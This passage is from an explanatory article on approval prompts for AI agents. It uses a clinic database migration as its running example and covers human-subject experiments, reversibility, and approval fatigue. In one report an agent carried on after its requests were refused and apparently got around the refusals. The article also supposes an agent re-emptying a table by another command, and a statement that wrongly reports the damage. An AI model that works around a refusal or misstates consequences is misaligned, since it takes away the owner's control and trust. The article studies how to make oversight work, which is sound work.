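| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

People with a conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Approval rates fell with every step, for legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones. A prompt that only frightened people would have the same effect, so the percentages alone do not show whether participants got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

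### Better judgement or more refusals

The last column of the table separates these possibilities. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well someone tells two kinds of cases apart, whatever their general tendency to say yes. Hossain and colleagues do not report it. The values here are a new calculation from their published approval counts, using this formula:

> d′ = z(share of legitimate requests approved) − z(share of unsafe requests approved)

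The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, about 84 percent becomes 1, and about 16 percent becomes −1. For the conventional prompt, the calculation is 1.383 − 0.126 = 1.257, or about 1.26. A higher score means that people told the two kinds of request apart better. Someone who approved both kinds equally often would score 0, whether they approved nearly everything or nearly nothing.

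The index d′ rises from 1.26 with the conventional prompt to 1.77 with the consequence statement, so participants seem to have judged requests better, not just refused more often. People with the consequence statement approved 24.2 percent of unsafe requests and 85.8 percent of legitimate ones. If people with the conventional prompt had reached the same 24.2 percent only by becoming more cautious, with d′ still at 1.26, they would have approved only about 71 percent of legitimate requests. The higher comprehension scores with the consequence statement also suggest that participants understood more.

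The experiment gives strong evidence that people with the fullest explanation approved fewer unsafe requests than people with the conventional prompt, but weaker evidence that they were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The rise in d′, which measures that ability, is about 0.5, and its margin of error is slightly larger than that, even if every decision is treated as independent. The calculation also pools everyone's decisions, although some people are more cautious than others and some requests are harder to judge.

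### Why the last step is uncertain

The comparison between the log and the consequence statement matters most for designers because it isolates the benefit of organising existing facts. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the statement, a difference of 8.3 percentage points.

Ten approvals are too few to settle the question. The margin of error would be about 11 points even if all the decisions were independent, and they were not, because each person made six of these decisions and the same scenarios recurred. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The statement probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm. The researchers did not register their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

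The median decision was about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log. This fits the argument about the effort of checking, since the software assembles the evidence for the reader. But when a violation depended on several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with each interface, possibly because one short summary cannot explain a long chain of steps.

Even if the improvement is real, it might be less attractive in everyday use, where few requests may be unsafe. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those shown conventional prompts would approve between five and six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With consequence statements, they would approve between two and three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. The extra refusals would be worthwhile if an unsafe request could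 destroy a clinic's bookings and a mistaken refusal led only to a short conversation with the agent, but not if the requests were for changes to the colour of a web page.

### The clinic's change in four styles

Suppose the clinic owner had asked the agent to add text reminders and had also written "Keep all existing bookings." The change to the appointments table is ready for the live system. A conventional prompt could be as short as this:

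> Update the booking system so that it can send text reminders?

The exact-action version contains what the software is about to run:

> Run migration 0042 on the production database?
>
> DROP TABLE appointments; CREATE TABLE appointments (…, mobile_number, sms_consent);

The chronological log adds the owner's instruction and the agent's earlier steps:

> Your instruction: "Add text reminders. Keep all existing bookings."
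>
> 1. Opened the code of the booking system.
> 2. Counted the rows in the production table "appointments": 3,180, of which 412 have a future date.
> 3. Wrote migration 0042, which drops the table "appointments" and creates an empty table with the same name.
> 4. Ran 38 tests in staging. All passed.
> 5. Checked the backups. The latest is from Sunday, 11 p.m.
>
> Waiting for approval: run migration 0042 on the production database.

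The consequence statement uses the same facts:

> Your instruction: "Add text reminders. Keep all existing bookings."
>
> Waiting for approval: run migration 0042 on the production database.
>
> This would delete all 3,180 appointments in the live system, including 412 that have not taken place yet. The latest backup is from Sunday, 11 p.m. (Based on steps 2, 3 and 5.)

In the experiment, the exact-action prompt led to fewer unsafe approvals than the conventional one, but the details it showed were things like file names and recipients, which anyone can understand. Showing the clinic owner "DROP TABLE" would probably help much less. For the owner, the consequence statement has to translate the command into plain language as well as connect the steps, and Hossain and colleagues did not test translation separately.

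Some approval prompts show a command without its effects. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Prompts of this kind were part of the cause in 31 of them.

### What "can be undone" has to mean

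Software developers also want prompts to cover recovery. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 69 percent were less willing to allow deletions than other actions, and another 23 percent would never allow them. One interviewee preferred to do any justified deletion personally and relied on backups to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back.

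A simple "yes" could mislead the owner. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be fully restored only if someone recorded it completely, the person responsible can put it back without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. The clinic's change fails the first condition because Sunday's backup lacks the bookings made since then. It could also fail the third if a patient checks online, finds no record of an appointment and books with another clinic.

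Restoring a copy can also destroy newer work. In their experiments with files, Waghmare and Sufi replaced a changed file with the saved version after someone else had edited it. The original text came back, but the other person's edits disappeared. An honest line in the clinic's prompt would therefore read:

> This update can only be partly undone. Restoring Sunday's backup would bring back the older appointments, but not those made since Sunday night. It would also erase any booking made after the update.

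Information about recovery can also determine whether a prompt is necessary. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel, similar to the delay that protects deleted databases at Railway. The owner then sees fewer prompts, mostly about changes that are hard to reverse.

### What repeated prompts do to attention

When people see too many prompts, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. It reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93 percent of prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. These rates do not prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

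In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, during each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may not have cared what happened to the test system. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated replacement for these prompts. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a prompt for every action.

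The same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. This suggests that people engage more with a few larger decisions than with many small ones, although the users may have rejected plans because they wanted different features rather than because they noticed dangers.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar trend over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Reviewers also wrote roughly a fifth fewer comments on the code as they gained experience. They did not become more lenient towards changes written by people. The researchers think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no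 measure of the code's quality, and the agents may have improved during those months.

Practitioners report the same thing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34 percent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 21 percent approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". These practitioners can read the commands, so a clinic owner who finds each prompt harder to understand might stop checking the requests sooner.

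Fatigue could change the ranking of the three arrangements that Yan compared. Participants spent about two minutes on their decisions, too little time for much fatigue to develop. Requiring approval for every action blocked the most overreach in that time, but it also produced the most prompts, so its advantage might shrink over weeks of use.

Consequence statements can also cause fatigue. They took about twice as long to read as conventional prompts, and participants found them more demanding. An owner who received 50 a day would spend nearly half an hour on them and would probably start skimming within a week. These statements are therefore best reserved for the few changes that could cause lasting harm.

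Another way to reduce interruptions is to hold back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, as a file system built by Zhong and colleagues does. The user reviews one list of the files the agent has added, changed or deleted, instead of predicting the effect of each command. In 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still have rejected it in the other three. For the clinic, the equivalent would be a list of appointments that are about to disappear.

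### How software maintenance differs

Neither approval experiment involved software maintenance. Yan's participants judged purchases, messages and personal records, and Hossain and colleagues' participants judged office work. Most people know from experience what it means to post something publicly or send a file to an auditor, but not what it means to run a database migration. They might therefore do worse with a conventional prompt for a migration, and a good translation might help them more than it helped the participants in these studies.

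Harmful requests were also much more common than they would be at a clinic. They made up 7 of the 18 actions in one experiment and half of the requests in the other. People who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to stay alert, whereas a clinic owner might approve harmless updates for a year before getting one that would delete the appointments.

For some changes, a layperson cannot recognise an acceptable option. Unlike refusing a lounge pass, which does no harm, refusing a security update leaves the clinic vulnerable to attack. A maintenance prompt should therefore also explain what happens if the owner refuses, which the prompts in these experiments did not do.

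Refusing an action may not prevent its outcome either. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent that was looking for a fault. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner thought it had found a way around the refusals. If the clinic owner refuses migration 0042, the agent might write another migration that empties the table by a different command. The owner would be safer refusing the outcome, for example by replying "Do not remove any existing appointment", and safer still if the software enforced that limit.

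The researchers prepared the scenarios, so every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. At the clinic, software would have to produce the statement, and it could mistakenly count the appointments in staging, which holds only a few made-up bookings. The prompt might then read "This would delete 6 test appointments." The owner would have good reason to approve it, perhaps with more confidence than if there were no explanation. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice wrong or incomplete statements, which their own study did not do.
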